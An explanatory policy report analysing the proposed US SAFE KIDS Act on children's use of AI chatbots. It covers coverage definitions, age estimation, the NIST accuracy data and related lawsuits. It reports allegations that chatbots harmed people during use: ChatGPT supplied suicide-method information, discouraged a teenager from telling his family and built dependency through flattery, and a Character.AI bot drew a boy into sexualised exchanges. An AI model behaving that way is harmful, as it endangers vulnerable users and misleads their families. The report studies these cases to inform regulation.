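# The SAFE KIDS Act: Senator Curtis's Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots

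## The bill, its sponsors and the harms it responds to

On 23 June 2026, US Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), which would set federal rules for AI chatbots that children can use. Its full name is the Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act. Companies that offer chatbots would have to estimate their users' ages and treat all users as children (under 18) unless they had verified them as adults. They would have to assess and reduce the risks to children before launch, keep their chatbots from producing certain sexual, dangerous or manipulative content, offer parental controls, and follow a set procedure when a conversation suggests that a user is in danger. The bill would also ban advertising to children and the sale of their personal information without a parent's consent, and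 require each company to pay for an independent audit every year.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the Senate's official record, *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act* (2026). Curtis sits on that committee, and Schiff sits on the Judiciary Committee, which has been working on its own chatbot bills. PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *S. 4855 (119th)*, still lists the bill as in committee. But parts of it went into other bills in August 2026, when a Senate committee approved the four measures described in Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

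### Chatbots, the FTC and the way a bill becomes law

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. Older chatbots picked their answers from a script. Current ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The company can shape how the model tends to answer, but nobody there writes or reads each answer before the user sees it. Because no company could approve every reply in advance, much of the bill concerns testing, limits and procedures.

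A companion chatbot is one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Character.AI, a well-known example, lets users talk with invented characters. A general-purpose chatbot can also become a companion, for instance when a teenager who uses it for homework starts confiding in it. The SAFE KIDS Act would cover both general-purpose and companion chatbots, and the two deaths mentioned most often in the debate involved one of each.

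The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US consumer protection agency. Its central power is to enforce a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it also enforces the federal law on the online data of children under 13. It investigates companies and takes them to court after their products go on sale, rather than licensing products beforehand. Under S. 4855, it would keep that role and gain new ones, including setting standards for auditors and running a channel for parents, teachers and researchers to report incidents.

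After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate sends it to a committee. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on it. If the committee approves the bill, it goes to the full Senate, where opponents can usually force its supporters to find 60 votes out of 100. The House of Representatives must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. Most bills never reach a markup, but members sometimes copy provisions from a stalled bill into one that is advancing. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so Curtis and Schiff would have to introduce theirs again.

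### The harms the sponsors cite

The sponsors acknowledge that chatbots can help children learn. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Curtis, says that without proper safeguards, chatbots also expose children to harmful content, encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and collect sensitive personal information.

Schiff is most concerned about companionship. In his office's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), he describes chatbots as holding the power of the whole internet "in a humanlike form" and argues that impressionable children need protection both from what chatbots produce and from the companies that gather the data. Curtis speaks more about clear standards and about parents, who "deserve confidence" in the tools their children use. His office also promises, in *Curtis, Schiff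 Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, to preserve American leadership in innovation, a signal to colleagues who fear that regulation will slow the industry.

The sponsors argue from cases, and neither the two releases nor the one-page summary cites a study or a statistic. Schiff refers to "tragic stories", and the release from his office names one child, Adam Raine. After Raine's death, Schiff and California's other senator, Alex Padilla, urged the FTC to address the risks that chatbots pose to children and teenagers.

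The list of "covered harms" in the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) includes suicide, self-harm, sexual exploitation and severe psychological harm. It also includes financial harm and unlawful discrimination, which the sponsors do not mention in their published case for the bill. A harm counts only if use of a chatbot "proximately caused" it, a legal term for a cause close enough to the injury to carry responsibility for it. In the Raine case, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT was such a cause.

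### Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. After his death, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found his conversations with the chatbot on his phone. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco for wrongful death.

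The Raines allege that their son began confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT within about two months. They say it encouraged him to think positively at first, but from January 2025 gave him information about ways to end his life. Although it often advised him to seek help, they say, it also discouraged him several times from telling his family. They blame decisions at OpenAI. They say the company removed a safeguard that cut off conversations about suicide before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and that nobody acted when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages. They also say OpenAI gave the model a warm, humanlike manner that kept people talking and made them attached to it.

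OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death devastating but denying responsibility. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had got around its warnings by presenting his questions as research for a fictional character. It also argued that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using ChatGPT, had found information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service, and had broken the terms of use. By then OpenAI had announced changes to ChatGPT, including quicker referrals to crisis resources and parental controls.

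Many of these claims can be true together. A chatbot can show a helpline number a hundred times and continue the conversation each time, so the number of referrals does not show whether the safeguard worked. Adam's earlier history is relevant to a separate question, whether he would have died anyway. A court has to consider both questions, but a legislator drafting rules for future products can act on the first without resolving the second. The bill's crisis procedure does this by addressing what happens after the first referral. It would require companies to plan for a child who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts.

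The Raines' case is still open. At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy coordinated it with other suits over ChatGPT, so one judge can handle their shared evidence and legal questions while each family keeps its own claim. The order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine suit among the coordinated cases. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the total as 13, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives 12, all on hold at that point until a trial judge took over. The group has probably grown since. Four more suits reached the San Francisco court in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, and the lawyers expect them to join. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI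 Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026, it was still unsettled whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

The companion-app case is older and ended sooner. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming romantically and sexually attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. He had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a federal lawsuit against the company, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into sexualised exchanges and prompted him to kill himself, as the ABA Journal reported in *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.

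Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, and Google said it had neither built nor run the app. The judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia, and they settled four more cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which could not obtain the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described the deal as "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or return to court. The best-known case about a companion chatbot therefore produced no finding about what the chatbot did or whether it caused the death.

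Both families testified before Congress in September 2025. In April 2026, the Raines and Garcia signed a letter to leading senators, which Axios published in *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*. They backed the GUARD Act, a stricter bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and warned against proposals that put most of the burden on parents and children. The parents whose losses drive the debate had therefore already asked for something tougher than parental controls, though they signed the letter two months before the SAFE KIDS Act and were not responding to Curtis and Schiff's bill.

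Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, with much of the emphasis on what it told parents. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitation of human emotion to build dependency, and of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to identify which users were children. The alleged harms are close to those that Curtis and Schiff list. These too are allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them.

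### How many teenagers use chatbots, and what is known about harm

There is good evidence on how many teenagers use chatbots and why. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 for *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*. It found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day. *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), Pew's follow-up report from the same survey, found that the most common uses were looking things up and getting help with schoolwork, each reported by more than half of teenagers. It also found that 12% had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, which would be roughly two and a half million people across the whole age group.

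Other surveys give higher figures for companionship, largely because they ask about something broader. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,060 teenagers of the same ages in spring 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It reported that 72% had tried an "AI companion" at least once, which would include someone who chatted with a fictional character once out of curiosity, and that 52% used one a few times a month or more. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, which included role-play, practising conversation and friendship as well as emotional support. Pew's 12% is a better guide to how many teenagers turn to a chatbot when something is wrong, though it does not show how often they do so.

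McBain and colleagues (2025) found a similar number using a different method in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. Of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, about 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Of those who had, two-thirds did so at least monthly, and more than nine in ten said the advice had helped. However, people who feel helped may still have received bad advice, and a survey cannot include anyone who died.

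None of these studies measures harm. To show that chatbots raise the risk of suicide or depression, researchers would have to compare similar teenagers who do and do not use them and follow both groups over time, because teenagers who are already lonely or distressed may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or some 1.2 million people of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That estimate does not show how many of them were better or worse off for using ChatGPT.

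The lawsuits provide detail that the surveys lack. Chat logs can show that a safeguard failed and how, but not how often this happens among millions of users, a point pressed by sceptics of the current wave of legislation. Ambrose (2026) warns against "moral panic" in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank. Ambrose supports transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, but opposes age verification, content restrictions and outright bans, which Ambrose believes failed on social media. The SAFE KIDS Act includes some of the measures Ambrose supports and some that Ambrose opposes.

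There is little evidence on how often these harms occur, which weakens the case for some parts of the bill more than others. A company hardly needs a population study to justify a working crisis procedure, since the procedure doesn't burden most users and the failures recorded in the logs are grave. Measures that affect every user, such as age checks, need a stronger case because they burden the many people who were never at risk.

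### When each duty would fall due

The Act would take effect 180 days after enactment. Its main safety duties would then apply to both new chatbots and those already open to children, so in practice a product like ChatGPT would have to meet the "before launch" duties by day 180. The FTC would have to open its incident-reporting channel and publish a page of links to companies' child safety policies by the same day. The bill sets no date for the FTC's audit standards, although the yearly audits depend on them.

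The sponsors' section-by-section summary, *SAFE KIDS Act* (Office of Senator Curtis, 2026), refers to new risk assessments before "major updates". The bill's wording is "a materially different feature or version", and it leaves providers to judge what is material.

| When | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| 180 days after enactment | Comply with the Act, including for chatbots already on the market |
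| Before launch to children | Assess the risks, put safeguards in place, publish a child safety policy and prepare a crisis-response protocol |
| Before a major update | Carry out a new risk assessment |
| At least every 30 minutes of use | Remind a child that the chatbot is an AI system |
| Every year | Repeat the risk assessment and undergo an independent audit |
| Within 90 days of completing an audit | Send the audit report to the FTC |
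| Within 90 days of sending that report | Publish a summary of it |
| "Periodically", with no fixed interval | Check the estimated age of each account again |

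## Deciding which products and companies are covered

Every duty in the SAFE KIDS Act falls on a "provider of an AI chatbot", so the definitions of those terms determine who would have to comply. The bill defines a chatbot by how the software works, whatever the company calls it, so it initially treats a homework assistant and a romantic companion the same way.

An AI system must meet two conditions to be covered. Its provider must not have fully predetermined its responses, which excludes scripted bots. It must also accept "open-ended" input, in ordinary language or a mix of forms such as speech and pictures, and adapt its output to that input. A weather app that composes a new forecast every morning meets the first condition but not the second, because users can't ask it questions or give it other open-ended input.

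Almost every conversational product that runs on a large language model passes both tests. In *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, a survey of state and federal bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck and Fryc (2026) found much the same two tests in several earlier proposals and ranked that approach third of five from broadest to narrowest. The broadest definitions may cover even scripted customer-service menus, while the narrowest cover only humanlike chatbots that minors are likely to use and that have at least a million monthly users. Since the SAFE KIDS Act's tests are so easy to pass, most disputes would be about its exclusions.

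### The exclusions and the instruction to read broadly

Some exclusions apply to systems "used only for" customer service, a company's operations, or an organisation's internal research and technical assistance. The exclusion for internal tools applies only if the deployment is "not intended for use by minors". Schools count as organisations here, so the Act would cover a research assistant for pupils but not the same assistant for teachers. On the natural reading, this condition doesn't extend to customer service, so a toy shop's help bot would stay outside the Act even if most of its users were nine years old.

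The bill also excludes any system whose responses are "limited to contextualized replies", but it doesn't explain the phrase. This is a problem because the second test for being a chatbot is that the output is "context-responsive". Read literally, the exclusion could remove nearly everything the definition covers. A court would probably adopt a narrower reading, perhaps excluding only tools that do nothing but react to material already on the screen, such as the short replies an email program suggests.

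The GUARD Act, Senator Hawley's stricter bill, uses the same phrase in a narrower exclusion. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) exempts a system only if its replies are contextualized *and* it cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. The U.S. Senate text of the SAFE KIDS Act joins the two conditions with "or", so either is enough. A company with a wide-ranging product could therefore argue that contextualized replies alone exempt the product, which it could not do under Hawley's bill. The "or" may be a drafting error, since Gluck and Fryc describe the usual exclusion as a single one, for contextualized replies on narrow topics.

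The narrow-purpose exclusion is clearer, but it depends on a system being "unable" to respond on other topics. Many specialised products are general models with an instruction to stay on the subject, and users often get around that instruction. A provider would say that the product refuses other topics, but an auditor who got it to discuss self-harm in ten minutes could reasonably conclude that it is able to discuss them.

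Despite these exclusions, the bill requires a broad interpretation of "AI chatbot" that includes every update and new version. This should favor coverage in close cases, but it doesn't define "contextualized replies". The FTC could define the term, because the bill lets it issue whatever rules are necessary to carry out the Act, but it doesn't have to do so before companies must comply.

### Who counts as a provider

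A provider is any "person", which in law includes a company, who makes an AI chatbot available to a user in the United States. The definition covers providers of any size, including those that offer the chatbot for free or use a model built by someone else. It also covers providers with no child users, so a company that sells a general assistant only to adults would still have to estimate users' ages and pay for the yearly audit.

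Suppose a four-person firm builds a study app and pays OpenAI for each question its model answers. The firm makes the chatbot available to students, so it appears to be a provider with the full set of duties. It is less clear whether OpenAI is also a provider. OpenAI supplies the model but may never deal with the students, and no clause in the bill divides responsibility between the two companies. The bill does address outsourced age estimation, and it leaves liability for that with the provider.

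Coltrane Kubo of Aidgentic, a small automation company, objected to this kind of arrangement when Hawaii's legislature considered a chatbot bill, SB 3001. In a statement in the same hearing file as Tolentino (2026), *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs*, Kubo argued that the important safeguards are inside the model, where the firm building on it cannot access them, and compared the result to blaming a website builder for a flaw in the browser. Hawaii's bill went further than the SAFE KIDS Act by expressly protecting the model's developer from liability for another company's chatbot. Google wanted to keep that protection and proposed new wording for it in March, in a statement published with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026).

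The SAFE KIDS Act mostly wouldn't require a small firm to guarantee what someone else's model will write, which Kubo is right to say it cannot do. The bill would require measures that "reasonably mitigate" risk, and its content rules apply to providers who act knowingly or recklessly. Many of the other requirements, such as time limits, reminders and notices to parents, concern the app itself, which the firm controls. The stronger complaint is about cost, since a four-person firm would need an independent audit every year, just as Google would.

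The definition may also cover app stores, since they make chatbots available in the ordinary sense of the words. The SAFE KIDS Act has no exemption for them. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), the original version of SB 3001, exempted app stores and search engines that merely provide access to a chatbot.

### Eight products

| Product | Result | Words that decide it |
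|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Covered | "open-ended" input, with no narrow purpose |
| Companion app | Covered | The same words |
| Shop's help bot | Excluded if it does nothing else | "used only for" customer service |
| Mathematics tutor | Excluded if it cannot leave the subject | "unable to respond" on other topics |
| Video-game character | Unclear | "narrow specified purpose" |
| Talking toy | Covered if it converses freely | "natural-language or multimodal" input |
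| AI answers in a search engine | Unclear | "limited to contextualized replies" |
| Open-weight model run at home | Unclear | "makes an AI chatbot available" |

A companion app could not qualify for the exclusion by arguing that companionship is its narrow purpose. The exclusion concerns the range of topics an app can discuss, and a useful companion has to discuss more than one.

A shop's customer service bot could lose its exclusion from the SAFE KIDS Act if customers also regularly use it to write essays. California's companion chatbot law has a similar "used only for" exclusion, and Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* points out that a bot may serve mainly for customer service and still be capable of meeting a user's social needs. Coverage under the SAFE KIDS Act doesn't depend on social needs, so any regular use beyond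 customer service could be enough to lose the exclusion. A shop could protect itself by restricting the bot to its own products and orders, which might also bring it under the narrow-purpose exclusion.

Whether the bill covers the mathematics tutor depends on how well the restriction holds. A tutor for all school subjects would almost certainly be covered, because the bill has no exemption for education. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), known as the CHATBOT Act, does exempt products limited to teaching a skill or subject. Both approaches leave a gap, because a pupil can type "I don't want to be here any more" into an algebra tutor, and a tutor that isn't covered would need no crisis procedure for it.

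Game characters with scripted lines fail the first test. A character that runs on a language model and answers whatever the player types passes both, so it would be covered unless its studio showed that it can't talk about anything beyond the game. California exempts video-game bots and stand-alone voice assistants. The SAFE KIDS Act exempts neither, so it covers a toy that holds an open conversation. The toymaker counts as the provider even if another company supplies the model, and would have to find a way for the toy to remind a child every half hour that it is an AI system.

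AI answers in a search engine seem to pass both tests because they respond to open-ended questions with text that nobody wrote in advance. They cover every subject, so the narrow-purpose exclusion doesn't apply. The search company would have to rely on "contextualized replies", arguing that a summary of search results responds only to the query and the pages found. That could work, because the "or" means that meeting one condition is enough. The argument would be less convincing for a search page that invites follow-up questions and remembers earlier ones.

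The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for anyone to download. A company that runs such a model on its own website is clearly a provider, but nobody fits that role well when a family runs a copy on its own computer. The developer released the model but can no longer check the user's age or send a reminder. The parent who installed it has literally made a chatbot available to a child, but the FTC polices commerce and is very unlikely to pursue a parent. The Act's duties would therefore probably not cover the child's conversations.

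### All chatbots, or only companions?

Adam Raine's case is the best argument for covering more than companion apps, because a law limited to products sold as companions would not have applied to ChatGPT, which he used. Senator Curtis's office emphasizes emotional support and companionship, which might suggest a bill limited to companion apps.

Legislators who prefer a narrower law have to decide what makes a chatbot a companion, and each answer has a weakness. The GUARD Act's original definition depends on what the developer intended, so a developer can avoid it by describing the product differently. California's definition depends on what the chatbot can do, which is harder to disguise. But any good general assistant can keep up a friendly conversation, so this narrow definition may be nearly as broad as the one it replaced. New York's law, as Gluck and Fryc summarise it, covers chatbots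 that remember earlier exchanges, ask unprompted questions and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. This is closer to the behaviour that worries parents, but a company could perhaps escape the law by switching off one of those features.

Critics of broad definitions object that they cover too many harmless products. Bos (2026), testifying for the technology trade group NetChoice, argued that the definition in Hawaii's bill could cover products with no plausible risk of the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made a similar complaint about the GUARD Act, warning that the bill's original definitions could cover nearly any system that gives humanlike responses. EFF later noted that those definitions could have included internet search engines. Its warning also applies to the SAFE KIDS Act, which uses almost the same tests.

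Narrowing the GUARD Act didn't satisfy its critics either. The Senate Judiciary Committee's version from May 2026 covers, among other things, chatbots that simulate an emotional interaction and respond to a user's emotional disclosures. EFF replied that this might include a customer-service bot trained to sympathise with an angry caller. A company facing fines of up to $250,000 might not want to test the definition, even though it seems unlikely to cover a bot that apologises for a late parcel.

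Much of this dispute arises because the SAFE KIDS Act ties every duty to a single definition, although a crisis procedure burdens most users far less than an age check does. The amended GUARD Act applies its criminal offences to chatbots in general, but its account and age-verification requirements only to companions. If the SAFE KIDS Act made a similar distinction, its broad definition would be much easier to defend.

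### Google and the exemption for built-in chatbots

Many children encounter chatbots inside other products, such as social networks or messaging apps. Whether a law covers these built-in chatbots matters a great deal to Google and Meta, and it became the main dispute in several states in 2026.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled a new Oregon law. All but Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots inside another service. The bills also limited who could sue, and most of the extra duties towards children depended on how much a company knew about a user's age. Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. The similar wording suggests some coordination but does not prove that Google wrote the bills. Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about its role or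 the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that includes Google, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had been consistent about what it wanted from legislators.

Hawaii's records show Google's requests in more detail. SB 3001 originally contradicted itself. Its definition included chatbots "integrated into" other platforms, but its exceptions removed any feature within another program that was not itself a conversational AI service. At the February hearing where Tolentino and Kubo also testified, Nahelani Parsons supported the bill for Google but asked for a change to the definition, saying the bill should not apply to tools such as the AI suggestions in Google Maps or the document summaries in Google Docs. Google also asked the state to require reminders every three hours instead of every hour and to remove several disclosure and safety provisions.

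The committees made many of these changes. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026) lists the three-hour interval, the deletions and a revised definition, and explains that they remove vague or duplicate language and match other states. It does not credit Google. The committees also added limits on the use of minors' data, which Google had not requested at that hearing, and kept a clause on unfair business practices that Google had wanted to delete. The record shows that Google had considerable influence over the text, but not full control of it.

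By March the wording about integrated systems was gone, but the exemption remained. In testimony published by the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI accountability, warned that Google's Gemini and Meta AI would be exempt. He was only partly right about Gemini, because its stand-alone app is not a feature of another product. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance gave a better example, Snapchat's My AI, which appears at the top of teenagers' chat lists and remembers past conversations. Snapchat could call it a feature of a messaging app. Google's examples, maps and document summaries, are very different, and an exemption written for them would not have needed to cover My AI.

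In April, negotiators from Hawaii's two chambers deleted the disputed definition. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep* (2026) instead recommended a bill about "AI companions," systems designed to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship.

The SAFE KIDS Act has no exemption for built-in chatbots, so it would cover Snapchat's My AI. The CHATBOT Act, which Curtis and Schiff also sponsor, would apply only to services that provide a chatbot as their "primary function". Under that wording, Snapchat could make the same argument Tobin feared in Hawaii.

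## Telling children from adults

Section 3 of the SAFE KIDS Act governs how the provider of a covered product would tell children from adults. Most of the provider's other duties concern only children and anyone the provider has to treat as a child. A child mistaken for an adult would go without the Act's protections, while an adult mistaken for a child would get a chatbot that interrupts every half hour to remind them it is an AI system and avoids subjects they may have good reason to raise.

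### The steps in section 3

Under the U.S. Senate text, a provider would work through roughly these steps for each user:

1. Treat the user as a child.
2. Estimate the age of the account's holder, or accept an age signal from the operating system or app store if the provider has no information that conflicts with it.
3. If two signals conflict, use the younger age.
4. If the result is "adult", treat the user as a child anyway if the provider knows, or "reasonably should have known", that the user is one.
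5. If the result is "child", keep treating the user as a child unless the provider has "actual knowledge" that the user is at least 18.
6. Review the account "periodically".

The first step covers cases where the provider has no information about a user's age. Someone who uses a chatbot without logging in has no account to examine, so they would get the child version whatever their age.

Steps four and five require less evidence to reclassify a user as a child than as an adult. If the software classes a user as an adult but the user mentions being in the sixth grade, the provider reasonably should have known that the user was a child. If a user classed as a child mentions twenty years of nursing, that strongly suggests the user is an adult, but it probably doesn't give the provider actual knowledge. Actual knowledge would take something firmer, such as an identity document, and even then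 the bill says only that the provider "may" treat the user as an adult. It doesn't require companies to give wrongly classified adults a way to prove their age.

How much a provider should have known about a user's age depends partly on what its chatbot can work out. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, tested this on ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. They wrote messages for imaginary children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match, and ran 1,050 experiments in December 2025 and January 2026. Some messages gave the child's age or school grade, while others only hinted at it through homework questions or favourite television programmes. Asked to estimate the user's age, the chatbots were right in 93% to 99% of the explicit cases. With hints alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on.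 None of the chatbots blocked any of the imaginary children, although all five companies' policies barred children under 13 (except, at Google, on parent-supervised accounts).

A company whose chatbot can state a child's age on request would struggle to argue that it could not have known the user was a child. Hints are weaker evidence, and they are weakest near the bill's age cutoff. A fondness for Peppa Pig suggests a five-year-old, but a conversation about exams hardly helps distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

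The rule on age signals from phones and app stores is unclear. The bill lists these signals under "alternatives to age estimation", yet under the bill a provider also "shall implement" estimation and must use it for the periodic reviews. The safest reading for a company is that a phone's signal can settle a user's status at first but can't replace the company's own system. For example, if a parent registers a tablet in an adult's name and a ten-year-old uses it, the tablet sends an adult signal. If the provider's own system estimates that the user is a child, the younger age applies.

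Preferring the younger age makes sense if missing a child is the worse mistake, since the child loses every protection in the Act while a misclassified adult loses some features. But if last year's signal still counts as a conflicting one, a user whom the software correctly flagged at 17 would be treated as a minor permanently, even after turning 18. A court or the FTC would presumably compare only current signals, though the bill doesn't say so.

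### Limits on age data, and a way around them

Section 3 would also bar providers from selling or sharing "age estimation data", or using it for anything except estimating age. They could keep it no longer than reasonably necessary for compliance, and would have to encrypt it in transit and protect it from unauthorised access.

These limits are easiest to apply to a selfie, which a company can delete once it has a result. They are much harder to apply to a system that infers age from behaviour, because it uses the user's conversations, which the company also needs to run the service. The bill doesn't define "age estimation data". If the term included ordinary chat records, the company couldn't use them to answer the user's next question, so the term must mean something narrower, perhaps the age result and anything collected specifically to produce it. On that reading, the bill would do little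 to limit behavioural profiling.

The ban on sharing is also narrower than it sounds, because the bill defines "share" as disclosure for a form of targeted advertising. Providers could still send a selfie to a contractor that checks ages. The clause also wouldn't stop them from giving the data to a government agency without charge, although the ban on other uses might.

A provider would also count as compliant with section 3 if, "to the satisfaction of the Commission", it had a system that met a "substantially similar" foreign, federal or state law on age checks. The section-by-section summary from Senator Curtis's office calls such systems "FTC-approved", but the bill creates no approval procedure, so a company might learn only during an investigation whether the FTC was satisfied. Because the clause covers all of section 3, the provider would also be exempt from the bill's limits on age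 data, leaving its users with whatever limits the other law contained.

### Does "verified" mean proof?

The bill treats users as children unless they are "verified" adults. People who work on age checks normally use "verification" to mean proof, such as an identity document, and "estimation" to mean an inference. But the bill's exception is for adults whom the provider has verified "pursuant to the standards of this section", and the only technology the section requires is estimation. Providers must also treat the resulting signal as the user's actual age range, which would have little point if an adult signal weren't enough to lift the restrictions.

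The bill is therefore better read as accepting an estimate that a user is 18 or over. But a cautious lawyer could still advise a client to demand documents. Most adults would never notice an age estimate, whereas a demand for documents would make each of them prove their age. The FTC could settle the question by rule.

The bill also sets no maximum error rate or minimum confidence level for the software, so each provider would decide for itself how many children it could miss and how many adults it could wrongly restrict.

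### Faces, behaviour and documents

Developers build facial age estimation systems by training a neural network on photographs of people whose ages are known. The network is a program that adjusts itself until it can estimate a person's age from the pixels of an unfamiliar face. Face recognition, by contrast, compares two images to establish who someone is. Age estimation needs only one image and no name, and the company can delete the photograph as soon as it has the estimate.

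Age estimates from faces are often wrong by a few years, so a service can set its threshold well above the legal age. Under a policy called Challenge 25, which suits both alcohol sales and websites, anyone estimated to be 25 or older passes, and everyone else has to show further evidence. A higher threshold lets fewer children through but also requires more adults to show that evidence.

Behavioural estimation infers a user's age from account activity, such as what they discuss and when they log in. A model learns which patterns are typical of teenagers and looks for them in every user's activity. The method needs no camera and can run continuously, which suits the bill's periodic reviews. But users cannot easily see why the model classified them as it did, and an adult who asks for help with algebra may be mistaken for a teenager.

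Document checks read a date of birth from a passport or driving licence, usually with a selfie to confirm that the document belongs to the person presenting it. They should be far more accurate near 18 than methods that estimate age. But they reveal the person's identity, exclude adults who have no suitable document, and can't show who uses the account after the check.

The review *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates age estimation as providing low to medium assurance. It finds that estimation is more inclusive than checking documents but tends to be least accurate for teenagers and young adults, the groups on either side of the bill's age cutoff.

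### Measured errors near 18

The main independent test of facial age estimation comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes this continuing trial, in which NIST runs developers' software on millions of visa, arrest, border and immigration-office photographs of people whose ages it knows. The August 2025 update covers 33 entries. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photographs, the average error ranged from 2.2 years, for Regula's software, to 5.9 years.

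With an average error of two years, a provider that set its threshold at exactly 18 would pass a large share of 17-year-olds. Challenge 25, which sets the threshold at 25, works much better. With that threshold, Regula's software passed 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds. The weakest entry passed 52% of 17-year-olds, so the choice of supplier matters at least as much as the choice of method. Regula's software also passed only 4% of 18-year-olds and 12% of 20-year-olds, so nearly all the youngest adults would have to provide further proof of age.

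The averages don't show differences between groups. Under Challenge 25, the newest entry from Yoti, a large supplier of age checks, passed about 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia and 2% of boys from the same region. Among 17-year-olds born in East Africa, it passed 11% of girls and about 1% of boys. Most of the other entries also passed more girls than boys. A chatbot company could therefore report a good overall rate while mistaking many more girls than boys for adults.

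Picture quality also affects accuracy. The errors were often larger on the border photographs, which officers take with a webcam and which probably resemble a teenager's selfie more than posed pictures from an immigration office do. Estimates also vary between pictures of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the software on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took over more than two decades. The average error ranged from three years to nearly eleven, and estimates from consecutive days typically differed by a year or more. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimated age shifted as he talked, smiled or took off his glasses. If a service allows repeated attempts, a 17-year-old could try again with a different expression. NIST's figures don't cover repeated attempts, make-up or disguises.

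Suppliers' age estimates are improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in the results of 15 May 2026, the developer Dermalog had the lowest rate of wrongly passing people under Challenge 25, at 1.7%, with a margin of one percentage point. It also reports that demographic gaps and average errors fell among the newest entries. The article doesn't state which ages or photographs the 1.7% covers, so that rate can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures. A NIST (2026) report card for one newcomer shows that the trial was still taking entries in June.

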